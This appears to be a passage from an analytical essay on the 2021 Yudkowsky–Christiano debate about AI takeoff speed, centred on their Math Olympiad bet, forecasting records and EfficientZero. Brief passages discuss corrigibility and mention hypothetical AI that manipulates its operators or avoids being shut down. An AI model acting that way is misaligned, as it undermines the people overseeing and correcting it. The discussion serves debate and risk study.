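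Christiano's post originally said that the winner should get twice, or 1.1 times, the other's weight. One commenter thought that was far too much, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 if Yudkowsky won, or Christiano's by 1.005 if Christiano won. Christiano replied that his figures came from treating the two men as experts whose forecasts are combined in a weighted average, or as bettors staking their credibility. He agreed that the figures were unreasonable as a recommendation and moved them to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, which is poor evidence about whose whole model of AI is right.

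For a reader who trusted both men equally beforehand, updating by a factor of two gives Yudkowsky 67 percent of the weight, and updating by a factor of 1.05 gives him 51 percent. The commenter also said the update should depend on the date, with a gold medal in 2022 counting for more than one in 2025. The medal came in 2025, the last year the bet covered.

### Silver in 2024

DeepMind came close a year earlier. In July 2024 it announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, at silver-medal level. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepMind said that people had translated the problems into a formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, so the result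 could not have counted for the bet even at gold level.

Some readers suspected that the translators had also given away part of the answer. Problem 6 asked for the smallest value of a certain number, and the formal statement that AlphaProof proved already contained the value, 2. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had assessed the proofs for DeepMind, explained that nobody had told the system what to prove. It had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and worked on a shortlist.

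So an AI had solved a problem 6, but this probably didn't count as the event to which Christiano had given 4 percent. The three days of running time would probably have disqualified the solution. The problem was also algebra, and under his procedure problem 3 replaces an algebraic problem 6 if problem 3 is combinatorics. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* said that DeepMind's systems couldn't do combinatorics, and thought they had been lucky with the type of problem set as problem 6. Manifold is a website where people bet on questions, mostly with play money, and one of its staff had set up this market under Christiano's post.

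Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him and would not count in Yudkowsky's favor. He had put the chance of "bronze or silver" at about 20 percent without giving it much thought. In 2025, he called the 2024 result a pretty good match for the kind of progress he had thought most likely, in which a theorem-proving program solves the geometry and the standard types of problem.

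### Gold in 2025

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July in Australia. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The announcement, discussed on LessWrong under the title *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), said that the model had worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former IMO medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

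DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. An advanced version of its Gemini model had also solved the first five problems within the time limit, working in ordinary language. DeepMind's claim was better supported than OpenAI's because the IMO's coordinators had graded the proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. DeepMind had given the model access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

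Neither system solved problem 6, the one hard combinatorics problem on the paper. Christiano's procedure counts a combinatorics problem in sixth place as the hardest, so the outcome he had given a 4 percent chance did not happen. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that the company's model had recognised that it didn't have a correct solution. Christiano's prediction would have failed a year later. Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the 2021 conversations, reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026. She had predicted that AI would solve the hardest problem that year, and found that AI progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of her predictions overall.

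The score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant no gold. One sceptic on LessWrong thought fairer judges might have put OpenAI slightly below the threshold. This hardly matters for the bet, because the official graders gave DeepMind full marks on five problems and the bet required only one success by anyone.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a wider objection without naming any company. He said a team of students could improve its results under looser rules. The team leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions, let them work together, or submit only the best of six attempts, and a team that failed could withdraw quietly. Tao would not comment on any result whose developers hadn't disclosed their methods beforehand. His objection is a sound warning against comparing AI systems with each other or with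 students, but it applies less to the bet, because Christiano had already said which of these things he would allow.

### Settling the bet

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a Manifold comment how he would judge the bet. The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in prose, but it had to choose a single final answer for each problem, and only complete solutions would count. The software and computers had to exist before the contest. Developers could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, but an AI could divide its time among a hundred approaches and select among them automatically. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week.

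Judging by their public statements, OpenAI and DeepMind met these conditions. Both used methods that explore many lines of reasoning, which Christiano permitted. OpenAI revealed little about how its system chose among them, so readers had to rely on the company's statement that nobody had picked the best proofs by hand.

Traders on Manifold had also been arguing about which contests could count. One wanted to test OpenAI's newer models on the 2024 problems and settle the question at once if the models reached gold. Another replied that an AI built after a contest may have seen the solutions in training. Christiano agreed with the second and said he would judge only by the 2025 IMO. He also considered a version in which developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and said he would have given that a 10 percent chance. He added that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky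 claimed victory on that basis, but it wouldn't be crazy, because the two of them would have been predicting different events.

The July results made this distinction unnecessary. The market had drifted down from around 85 percent earlier in the year to 45 percent three days before the contest. It jumped to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement, although the commenter who reported this on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet. A later comment there says that the market had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result. His confirmation was enough because the market's rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge the result.

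*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, gives a less definite verdict. It says the outcome was not "super clear cut", since Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. That fairly describes what Christiano cared about, but not the bet. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, though Christiano offered him extra credit if he wanted to bet on it, so there are no two forecasts to compare. If Yudkowsky had said 8 percent, which would keep the ratio between their gold forecasts, Christiano would have gained about 0.06 bit, a small fraction of what he lost on the medal.

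### Did it bear on takeoff?

Christiano listed questions that a gold medal would not help him answer, and they include most of what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. Both were optimistic about similar methods for theorem-proving, so he would learn little about the nature of intelligence from the result. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in theorem-proving had been low, so a sudden advance there would not be evidence against steady progress in crowded fields. He would also learn little about investment in economically important areas before AI transforms the world, because theorem-proving isn't one. He called the bet mostly a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

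But he also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. He would raise the second because a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement as models get bigger.

These numbers imply how closely he thought the two questions were linked. If gold had an 8 percent chance, and hard takeoff would have a 50 percent chance after it, the chance of both was 4 percent. Dividing by his 30 percent for hard takeoff gives gold a 13 percent chance if takeoff would be hard, against about 6 percent if it would be gradual. So even if he had been certain that Yudkowsky was right about takeoff, he would still have given gold a slightly lower chance than Yudkowsky did. A failure to win gold would have lowered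 his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30 to about 28 percent.

Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in some of the four years but not all, without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened, he would update "in the same direction" but less far. He gave no figure, but applied to his original estimates, the smaller update puts hard takeoff somewhere between 30 and 50 percent and transformative AI by 2040 between 25 and 40 percent. Mowshowitz notes that by July 2025 many people put the probability for 2040 far above 40 percent and gave 40 percent to dates like 2029, so the medal was by then a small part of the evidence on timelines.

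The best objection to treating the bet as a test of takeoff came from a commenter, who wrote that by the time Yudkowsky and Christiano got to the IMO, it was hard to remember which models of the world had produced their disagreement. People seemed to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano appeared to believe in both. An early gold medal is evidence against slow AI progress, but someone who expected fast, smooth progress would also have predicted it.

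The scores from 2024 to 2026 also look fairly smooth. The best AI result rose from 28 points to 35 and then to the maximum of 42, or one more problem each year. A silver-level system came a year before gold, which fits well with Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first. However, the way the systems worked changed a great deal. The 2024 result took up to three days and relied on human translation and specialised programs, while the 2025 models worked within the contest's time limit and read the questions as the students did. The jump was also much larger when compared with the language models the public could use at the time. Grok 4, a leading model that xAI had just released, scored 11.9 percent on the same problems, against 83 percent for the two gold-level systems.

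*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives another reason not to treat the medal as a leap. It found that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any AI had solved. It blamed bad luck for the lack of a problem of intermediate difficulty, which would have revealed more. Problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was unusually easy. More than 15 percent of the human contestants solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years.

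Before the contest, Greg Burnham's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published by Epoch AI, distinguished results that would produce headlines from results that would show something new. Burnham gave AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, a 70 percent chance of gold, nearly all of it from the chance that the year would have few hard combinatorics problems. He gave a language model only a 5 percent chance of producing a qualitatively creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6. Language models did solve problem 3, and he admitted that he hadn't expected them to get so good at proofs so soon. He still thought the important question was whether the solutions showed creativity.

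The surprise was mostly about the kind of AI that won. Christiano had worried mainly about a traditional theorem-prover having a lucky year, and at least one Manifold trader had expected the winner to be more than a language model. OpenAI said its success came from general-purpose training methods and letting the model reason for longer. This could matter for takeoff, since Yudkowsky thinks abilities in very different subjects may improve together, but the evidence in July 2025 was thin. As a reader on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* argued, a computer can in principle check any mathematical proof, so a method that works on proofs may not work on tasks where nobody can say for certain whether the AI succeeded. Christiano could also say he had predicted that general models would steadily get better at everything.

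### The forecasting records

The bet was the only scored prediction the two men had agreed on, at a time when LessWrong users were asking people with strong views about AI to commit to predictions. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* appeared there on 9 April 2022, and *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, which readers voted up to 340 points, followed on 20 May. Both linked to Christiano's post about the IMO, as did a reply to the second about six hours later.

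The complaint in the second title applies to both sides. Yudkowsky and Christiano had each cited GPT-3 in support of his own side, but neither had written down probabilities beforehand, so readers couldn't check either claim. Both gave probabilities for the IMO, but those forecasts are a single data point and don't make either man look like an especially good forecaster.

Other people gave higher probabilities at the time. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader said 30 percent. Another said that most people in deep learning were on Yudkowsky's side and would go higher than 16 percent, and Christiano agreed this was probably true. He was uneasy about it and would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. The new Manifold market stood at 58 percent until one trader bet it down to 40.

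The table gives each forecast's surprise in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. Lower is better, and the difference between two rows is the credit one forecaster earns from the other.

| Forecast in early 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise if gold | Surprise if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits | 0.3 bits |
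| A LessWrong commenter | 30% | 1.7 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Manifold, after the first large bet | 40% | 1.3 bits | 0.7 bits |

The market outscored Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, more than his margin over Christiano. It had only a few play-money traders in its first days, so its score is not strong evidence of foresight, and the anonymous commenter who gave 30 percent described the estimate as just an intuition. But if one bit is enough to prefer Yudkowsky's judgement to Christiano's, the same reasoning favors the commenter's judgement over Yudkowsky's by nearly as much. That is a good reason to make a smaller update, closer to the one Christiano's critic suggested.

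Christiano and Yudkowsky don't look slow to expect an AI gold medal when compared with most forecasters of 2021. In a chart that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median predicted date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Wei, who led OpenAI's project, forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and thought everybody else was too optimistic. Most people who gave gold better than even odds did so later. One LessWrong user bet $500 on it at even odds in early 2023, and another said that year that a gold medal by 2027 was more than 70 percent likely. They had more evidence than Christiano and Yudkowsky, including a year or more of rapid progress in language models.

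Christiano had explained his mistake on Manifold before anybody knew the result. He thought he had made the classic error of overestimating how hard the tasks in his own field are for a machine. Since he had raised his estimate within a week without seeing any new progress in AI, he didn't think the original figure was good evidence of his ability to forecast AI. A wish to be consistent had probably kept his final number too low as well. But he didn't attribute the whole miss to bias, because public progress in mathematics since 2021 had also been unusually fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

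Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky had chosen the topic from among many, and had naturally picked the one where they disagreed most. If Christiano's forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, an opponent who can choose the topic will find one of the bad ones, and the loss will make his forecasting look worse than it is. This is a reasonable but partial excuse, because Christiano had offered to let Yudkowsky choose, which implied that his forecasts would hold up fairly well even on his worst topic.

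## Did the participants change their views, and if not, why?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano changed his overall view of takeoff during the 2021 conversations. Both changed their minds about smaller things, usually on questions that involved a number. Yudkowsky withdrew a claim that a new AI result had refuted Christiano, and Christiano nearly doubled his estimate of how far AlphaZero was ahead of the trend. Participants blamed the lack of wider agreement on their attitudes to abstract argument, their different ways of imagining the future, communication problems and the chat format. All of these mattered somewhat, but the chats also contained very little evidence that could distinguish a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one, so it isn't clear that either man should have changed his view much.

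### Changes on the record

Yudkowsky opened the last takeoff log, a discussion with Christiano, by posting a graph of record AI results that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". In early November he partly took this back, arguing that if Christiano learned little from one surprising result in an unprofitable field, people shouldn't learn much from the graph either, because most of its records came from such fields too. Christiano answered that most things improve gradually when people work on them a lot.

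Yudkowsky also described a much slower change in his views. He told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had joined the chat, that arguing with Hanson had left him "much too conservative" about how soon AGI would come and how early AI would generalise. Karnofsky had thought Yudkowsky was keen on the possibility of a few people with $1–10 million a year overtaking laboratories that spend over $1 billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible but not his central expectation, because many recent results had come from huge spending on computing, which had been much less true in 2008. That brings him slightly closer to Christiano, whose case depends on heavy investment, but his reason was the field's recent history, not anything Christiano had said.

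Christiano's changes were also small. Apart from his change on AlphaZero, he mentioned in the September log of his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky that Carl Shulman had convinced him chimps wouldn't go to space. His earlier prediction, which he had never been very confident of, had involved "a very large planet of apes". He still attributed the chimps' limits to domesticity and culture more than to intelligence, so his argument about the step from chimps to humans barely changed.

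Cotra spent much of those sessions restating each man's view until he accepted the wording. She said she would think about one of Yudkowsky's arguments, which was that if bigger brains alone made animals much smarter, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because feeding the extra brain would have taken a smaller share of their food. Her first reaction was that this depends on how useful general intelligence would have been to a dinosaur.

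Shah's clearest change concerned alignment. In the log that MIRI dates to 6–14 November, he and Yudkowsky argued about "corrigibility", the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Shah's example was an AI that is unsure what people want, and therefore asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that such an AI cooperates only until it thinks it knows what they want, which is fine if its makers built it perfectly, but that corrigibility is supposed to protect people whose AI has come out wrong. Shah said the distinction between corrigibility in a well-built AI and corrigibility as protection against a badly built one was new to him, and thanked them for the discussion that led him to it.

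In the question session of March 2022, Shah said he hadn't particularly expected to come away believing a new model, and that he was bad at noticing when his views changed. He hadn't come to agree with Yudkowsky, but he was confident that he had become much better at passing an ideological Turing test for Yudkowsky's view, which means explaining it well enough to be taken for someone who holds it.

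### EfficientZero

The longest argument over a single piece of evidence was about EfficientZero, a program that learns old Atari games from about two hours of play. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict how a game will go and uses those predictions to plan. Yudkowsky posted the paper early in November and said that, if true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He thought Christiano couldn't dismiss the field as neglected, because MuZero was the central current model for approaching AGI and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

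The size of the jump was unclear. Shah calculated from the paper's first page that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as well as the previous best method. Yudkowsky considered that ratio almost meaningless and wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to catch up. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many as EfficientZero, but MuZero had also reached a higher level of performance. Christiano agreed that frames were the right unit. Gwern then guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it.

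Christiano didn't find a factor of four shocking. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold two years earlier, then twofold, and now fourfold again. That is a 32-fold gain in three years, or an average of about 3.2 times a year, so the latest year was only a little above average. The previous record for learning from so little play belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR made better predictions but did no planning, and EfficientZero combined the two methods. Christiano suspected that an academic asked in advance would have expected this to work, though he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would trust such a judgement in hindsight. He also thought the real gain was probably more than fourfold, and so at least possibly surprising.

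Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a jump of three, five or ten times was something Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse". Christiano said it was neither, and that the likelihood of such a jump depended on how fast the field was already moving, how many people had worked on it, and how directly they had aimed at that measure. If DeepMind had tried as hard as the new team and failed, he would have given the new team perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of big progress, and its success would have counted against him. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that the company had tried the method before focusing on data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind had also just released a similar result, and Christiano called the whole situation "really boring".

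Yudkowsky's best point was that if Christiano can excuse a jump because few people had worked on the problem for two years, the last step to AGI might also come from a line of research that few people had worked on for two years. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He ranked recent research from least to most crowded as EfficientZero, 2016 language modelling, 2014 computer vision, 2021 language modelling and 2021 computer vision, and he expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these. He would have been really surprised if EfficientZero, the Atari paper, had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots learn. This made clear what would count against his view, but it also meant that EfficientZero was little evidence about takeoff either way.

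The two men kept arguing after Gwern's estimate, until Karnofsky asked on 5 November why the conversation hadn't stopped there. Karnofsky had assumed Yudkowsky meant a jump of tenfold or more. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, and that he had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. A fourfold gain over two years, he said, would be standard software progress and wouldn't challenge Christiano's view at all. He had written to the paper's first author and was still waiting to hear whether Gwern's figure was right.

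On 26 November, Christiano named three developments that his view had favoured. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky if only one of the three had happened, so he should gain some credit when things turned out boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote "you win a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of credit for his view. He admitted that he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for the fact that such news usually turns out to be exaggerated. The next day Christiano said that the update was not that big, that its size was still uncertain, and that people should be able to mention possibly relevant results without staking much on them.

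Neither man said how likely he thought a challenging jump was. If the chance had been 20 percent on Yudkowsky's view and 10 percent on Christiano's, not seeing one would favour Christiano by 9 to 8. It would take about six such results in a row to double the odds.

The episode also made Yudkowsky's view harder to test. He had been drafting a story about the end of the world that began with a tenfold improvement in training speed. By the end of his exchange with Karnofsky, he planned to rewrite it around an innovation that looked like only a 20 percent gain but let an AI keep learning effectively while in use. In that story, the decisive innovation would barely stand out on a benchmark. Karnofsky pointed out that, if so, everybody should agree that a fourfold gain on Atari gave little reason to change their views.

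### Ngo's diagnosis

Ngo found Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence "not too implausible", but not compelling enough to support as much as Yudkowsky wanted them to. He concluded that the debates, like the one with Hanson, had been constrained by different attitudes to high-level abstractions such as recursive self-improvement and consequentialism (here, choosing actions by planning towards outcomes). Yudkowsky takes these abstractions as reliable guides to how powerful AI will behave, while Ngo thinks they apply less neatly. Ngo suggested that people stop debating Yudkowsky's view and try to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions, which might produce new explanations and clearer cruxes.

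The September log supports the diagnosis, because the two men sometimes looked up the same fact and drew opposite lessons from it. They disagreed, for example, about *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted the growth of computing power very well but failed completely when he used it to derive a date for human-level AI. Christiano remembered the date as about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The passage they found predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the second date, while Yudkowsky thought people were choosing the date that made the forecast look good in hindsight. Christiano conceded that waiting for a cheap computer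 made little sense as a method, but said the book's tone was clear, and neither man changed his opinion of extrapolating trends.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew opposite conclusions from elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones. Yudkowsky argued that if size were what mattered, elephants should have become generally intelligent long ago, so humans must have had better algorithms. Christiano replied that birds are smart with tiny brains, so evolution plainly doesn't build every clever brain an animal could support, and the stupidity of elephants proves little. Each said the example reduced the other's position to absurdity.

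Yudkowsky had his own version of Ngo's explanation. He contrasted thinking "people in the past were surprised, and I am also one of those people" with looking back on a past that seems reasonable and expecting an equally reasonable future. He thought the second style, Christiano's, "never works", and wasn't sure the difference could be resolved. Christiano found this perspective useful but didn't see how it favoured an abrupt takeoff. He has a point, because someone who expects to be surprised should also allow for takeoff being slower or stranger than Yudkowsky thinks.

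A drawback of Ngo's proposed cure is that someone who works hard to rederive Yudkowsky's conclusions may succeed because the conclusions are right or because they have picked up his habits, so the conclusions would still need checking against something outside the view. Shah's experience suggests that a person can get much better at explaining the view without adopting it, which is probably the most anyone can expect from the method.

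### One mainline or many possible worlds

In the question session MIRI set up after the last log, Matthew Gray (Vaniver on LessWrong) used Ngo's remarks to open the main thread. He felt that Yudkowsky spoke from one coherent picture of the world, while other people said things that were merely "not absurd". Yudkowsky often asked people for their "mainline", the one detailed future they find most likely and reason from. Gray wondered whether Yudkowsky was just better at expressing a complete picture, really thought differently, or had narrow models like everyone else but was more confident in them.

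Christiano said he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they thought and greatly in how they communicated. He said he had a complete picture too, but that his was a broad spread of possible worlds, and that he could use it to answer more questions than Yudkowsky could with his, giving probabilities instead of "the future is hard to predict". He described his method as drawing random samples of how things might go. He didn't consider "mainline" a good concept for most forecasts, and he distrusted neat stories that fit everything. He had joined the debate because he thought Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking.

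Shah agreed with him, and was more puzzled by the idea of a mainline. When he said that something might happen, he meant that it happened in a reasonable share of the futures he thought possible. He knew of no rule that justified treating a 5 percent probability as zero. He was happy to reason from one outcome on a simple question, such as whether rain will wet the pavement. But he thought that keeping a single hypothesis and discarding the rest was obviously a bad way to reason about something as uncertain as the future of AI.

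Soares thought this missed the complaint. A person can't hold thousands of worlds in mind, so they keep track of properties instead, such as "the AI is powerful" and "the AI is safe", and these may be incompatible. In his toy example, a person claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd, and defends the claim by showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd. To avoid this mistake, the person would have to produce one number with both properties, or, in the case of AI, describe one detailed future with all the hopeful features at once. Soares said almost nobody did this for hopeful AGI scenarios, and asked Shah to spell one out the next time he talked to Yudkowsky.

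Yudkowsky had made the same charge in the Shah and Yudkowsky log. He said an optimist might picture an AGI that "just helps humans" handing over complete instructions for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is. Because the phrase covers both, the optimist never notices that the powerful version isn't the safe one.

Shah didn't accept that this described him, and said he had the same trouble finding concrete detail in stories about doom. Both then tried to be more concrete. Shah suggested training AIs to translate the internal workings of a neural network into human concepts, and accepted Yudkowsky's point about distinguishing the different meanings of "help". Yudkowsky told a story in which a successor to MuZero learns from video games, internet text and puzzles, and then begins to manipulate its operators. Shah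 could accept much of that story. The concrete stories cleared up a misunderstanding, but the two still disagreed, mainly because Yudkowsky expected alignment to be far harder.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the most useful defence of the mainline. He compared it to finding one example that satisfies all the conditions in a mathematical model. The example needn't be likely, but it shows that the conditions can hold together and which details they leave open. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful, but said he often used it already and wouldn't call it a mainline prediction. So the disagreement about method was much smaller by the end of the thread.

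In the same session, Gray and Shah discussed a remaining, narrower question about bias, as the MIRI copy of the thread records. Half of all numbers are even and half are odd, so a person who treats the two properties as independent concludes that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Gray thought that this kind of mistake makes people too optimistic about solving hard problems. Shah replied that the mistake can also make an estimate too low. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the same method gives 12.5 percent for both, when the true figure is 25 percent. Gray answered that people searching for solutions tend to make the first kind of error, because they keep adding desirable features until the plan looks good. His real-life example was a plan to grow meat in tanks that would have to be both much bigger and much smaller. Shah accepted that his method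 would miss a contradiction he didn't know about, but did not accept that he was searching in this way.

Gray is probably right about people who design a plan feature by feature, and Shah about people who estimate how likely a given plan is to work. Neither mistake bears much on takeoff. Christiano was predicting a four-year doubling, not listing features he wanted. Yudkowsky thought the parts of that prediction couldn't happen in the real world, but he never claimed they contradicted one another.

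Christiano came closer to explaining the takeoff debate. He said that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible worlds. When somebody describes a world that breaks one of them, Yudkowsky finds it obviously improbable. The other person sees one scenario among many, unlikely only because it is detailed. Asking each for their mainline scenario doesn't help, because every detailed world is improbable on either view. They would have to discuss whether the regularity is real. Yudkowsky and Christiano did discuss that, mostly through evolution and the history of technology, but it was where they made the least progress.

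The roles also reversed when the subject was the next few years. In the last log, Christiano offered forecasts on almost anything, and Yudkowsky said this sounded as if Christiano should have "a full-blown storyline about the future". Christiano asked what that was and said storylines didn't seem like a good way to make predictions. He preferred to be asked a question about 2024 and answer with a median. Ngo noticed the reversal. He also cautioned, about Gray's original impression, that other people look just as shallow to somebody who is overconfident as to somebody who knows more than they do.

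### Misunderstanding and the chat room

The logs support Christiano's emphasis on communication. In September, Yudkowsky said he had long wished that Christiano would attach more concrete examples to his ideas, and Christiano replied that he had already offered ten quantities to bet on. By November, Christiano said he understood that Yudkowsky couldn't operate his model and had "mostly given up". Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't. For example, however he ran his version of Christiano's view, it implied that small teams should never have beaten large software companies between 1980 and 2000. Christiano thought the biggest misunderstanding might be that Yudkowsky treated Christiano's view as a scheme with rules, but his own as a normal view that gives probabilities.

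Shah and Yudkowsky spent part of an evening on a misunderstanding about the word "corrigibility". Shah's former colleagues at a Berkeley research centre had decided to treat MIRI's corrigibility and Christiano's corrigibility as separate concepts, and Shah forgot to say which he meant. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, read Christiano's essay on it and thought the two meanings were about the same.

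The chat format didn't help. Christiano complained that Discord, the chat service they were using, was bad for following several threads at once, and Cotra found its transcripts annoying to read, though Yudkowsky thought it had worked better than some formats. Yudkowsky once saw Christiano's estimate before making his own and couldn't ignore it, so they began hiding their figures until both had answered. Yudkowsky also proposed that they just talk about where AI would go in the next three years and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. Cotra suggested a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky feared it would be so much work that it would never happen.

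One conversation in November shows what they might have achieved with more time. Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence becomes useful late in its development. Humans needed a great deal of it before they could travel faster than a cheetah, and an investor in fast animals would have kept paying for better muscles and tendons almost until the first car. He thought investors in profitable robots might ignore the research that leads to AGI for the same reason. Christiano said he had no idea how the parts of the analogy were supposed to correspond, so they rebuilt it together, each confirming that he still agreed before they went on.

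Yudkowsky and Christiano took about fifteen minutes to find where they disagreed. Christiano cared less about when an AI could make a good robot than about when it could replace the people who design robots, and whether that would come an hour or two years before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the human pattern exactly, the gap would be about an hour, though this was not his median estimate. He thought that by the time an AI could replace robot designers, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

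They then found a disagreement that outsiders could investigate. Christiano thought the brains needed for research are similar to the brains needed to control a body well, and that a human brain fitted to an elephant's body would beat a real elephant without using tools. If so, the research ability that matters for takeoff would come with abilities that are useful and profitable much earlier. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux. Christiano said he could change his mind if he learned more about animals' motor skills. That alone wouldn't persuade him of a fast takeoff, but enough changes in his view of what AI is like would. Yudkowsky remarked that disagreeing about the past was proving more productive than disagreeing about the future, but he had to get ready for a call, and when the discussion resumed it went back to Atari.

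The format probably limited their progress on particular questions, and low expectations may have limited it more. Yudkowsky had doubted in September that they could resolve their difference in styles, and Christiano wrote in November that explaining his view was slow going and he was inclined to give up. Yudkowsky had also decided against putting in the effort to learn to beat skilled forecasters in particular fields, even though it might have won him prestige. Christiano thought that was fair, but the decision removed the most direct way for Yudkowsky to show that his style of thinking worked better.

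### Would more time have helped?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments that gave people with opposed views of AI far more time and structure than Yudkowsky and Christiano had. Its existential-risk tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts and others superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for good explanations and for persuading one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The institute reported that participants' views had barely converged after months of debate and millions of words.

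The second experiment, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

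One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer on a broader, longer-term question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years.

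These studies concern catastrophe, not takeoff speed, and Yudkowsky and Christiano would both have belonged to the worried group. But they make it hard to believe that Discord was the main problem, because people with months to talk, organisers to help them and rewards for persuasion didn't converge either. The second study suggests why. If the most informative question anyone can find would close only a twentieth of the gap when it is answered years later, then two months of talking about it should close very little.

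The same applies to the 2021 conversations, in which most of the arguments were old. Christiano's essay had been public for three years and Yudkowsky had published most of his examples by 2013, so each had presumably already allowed for much of what the other would say. The new evidence was EfficientZero, which turned out to be weak evidence, and some better numbers about Go. Their other disagreements depended on events that hadn't happened yet.

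That makes it only partly reasonable for them to keep their views. When two informed people disagree this much, each has some reason to move towards the other even if he can't follow the argument, since he might be the one who is mistaken. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so he had already left a good deal of room for being wrong. Yudkowsky left much less room on the four-year doubling, which he thought was massively overdetermined to fail, so the case for keeping his view is weaker.

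The largest change of view that either man tied to specific evidence concerned the Math Olympiad gold medal, an event outside the conversations. Christiano had said in advance that it would raise his probability of a hard takeoff.

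## Which side do events since 2021 favour?

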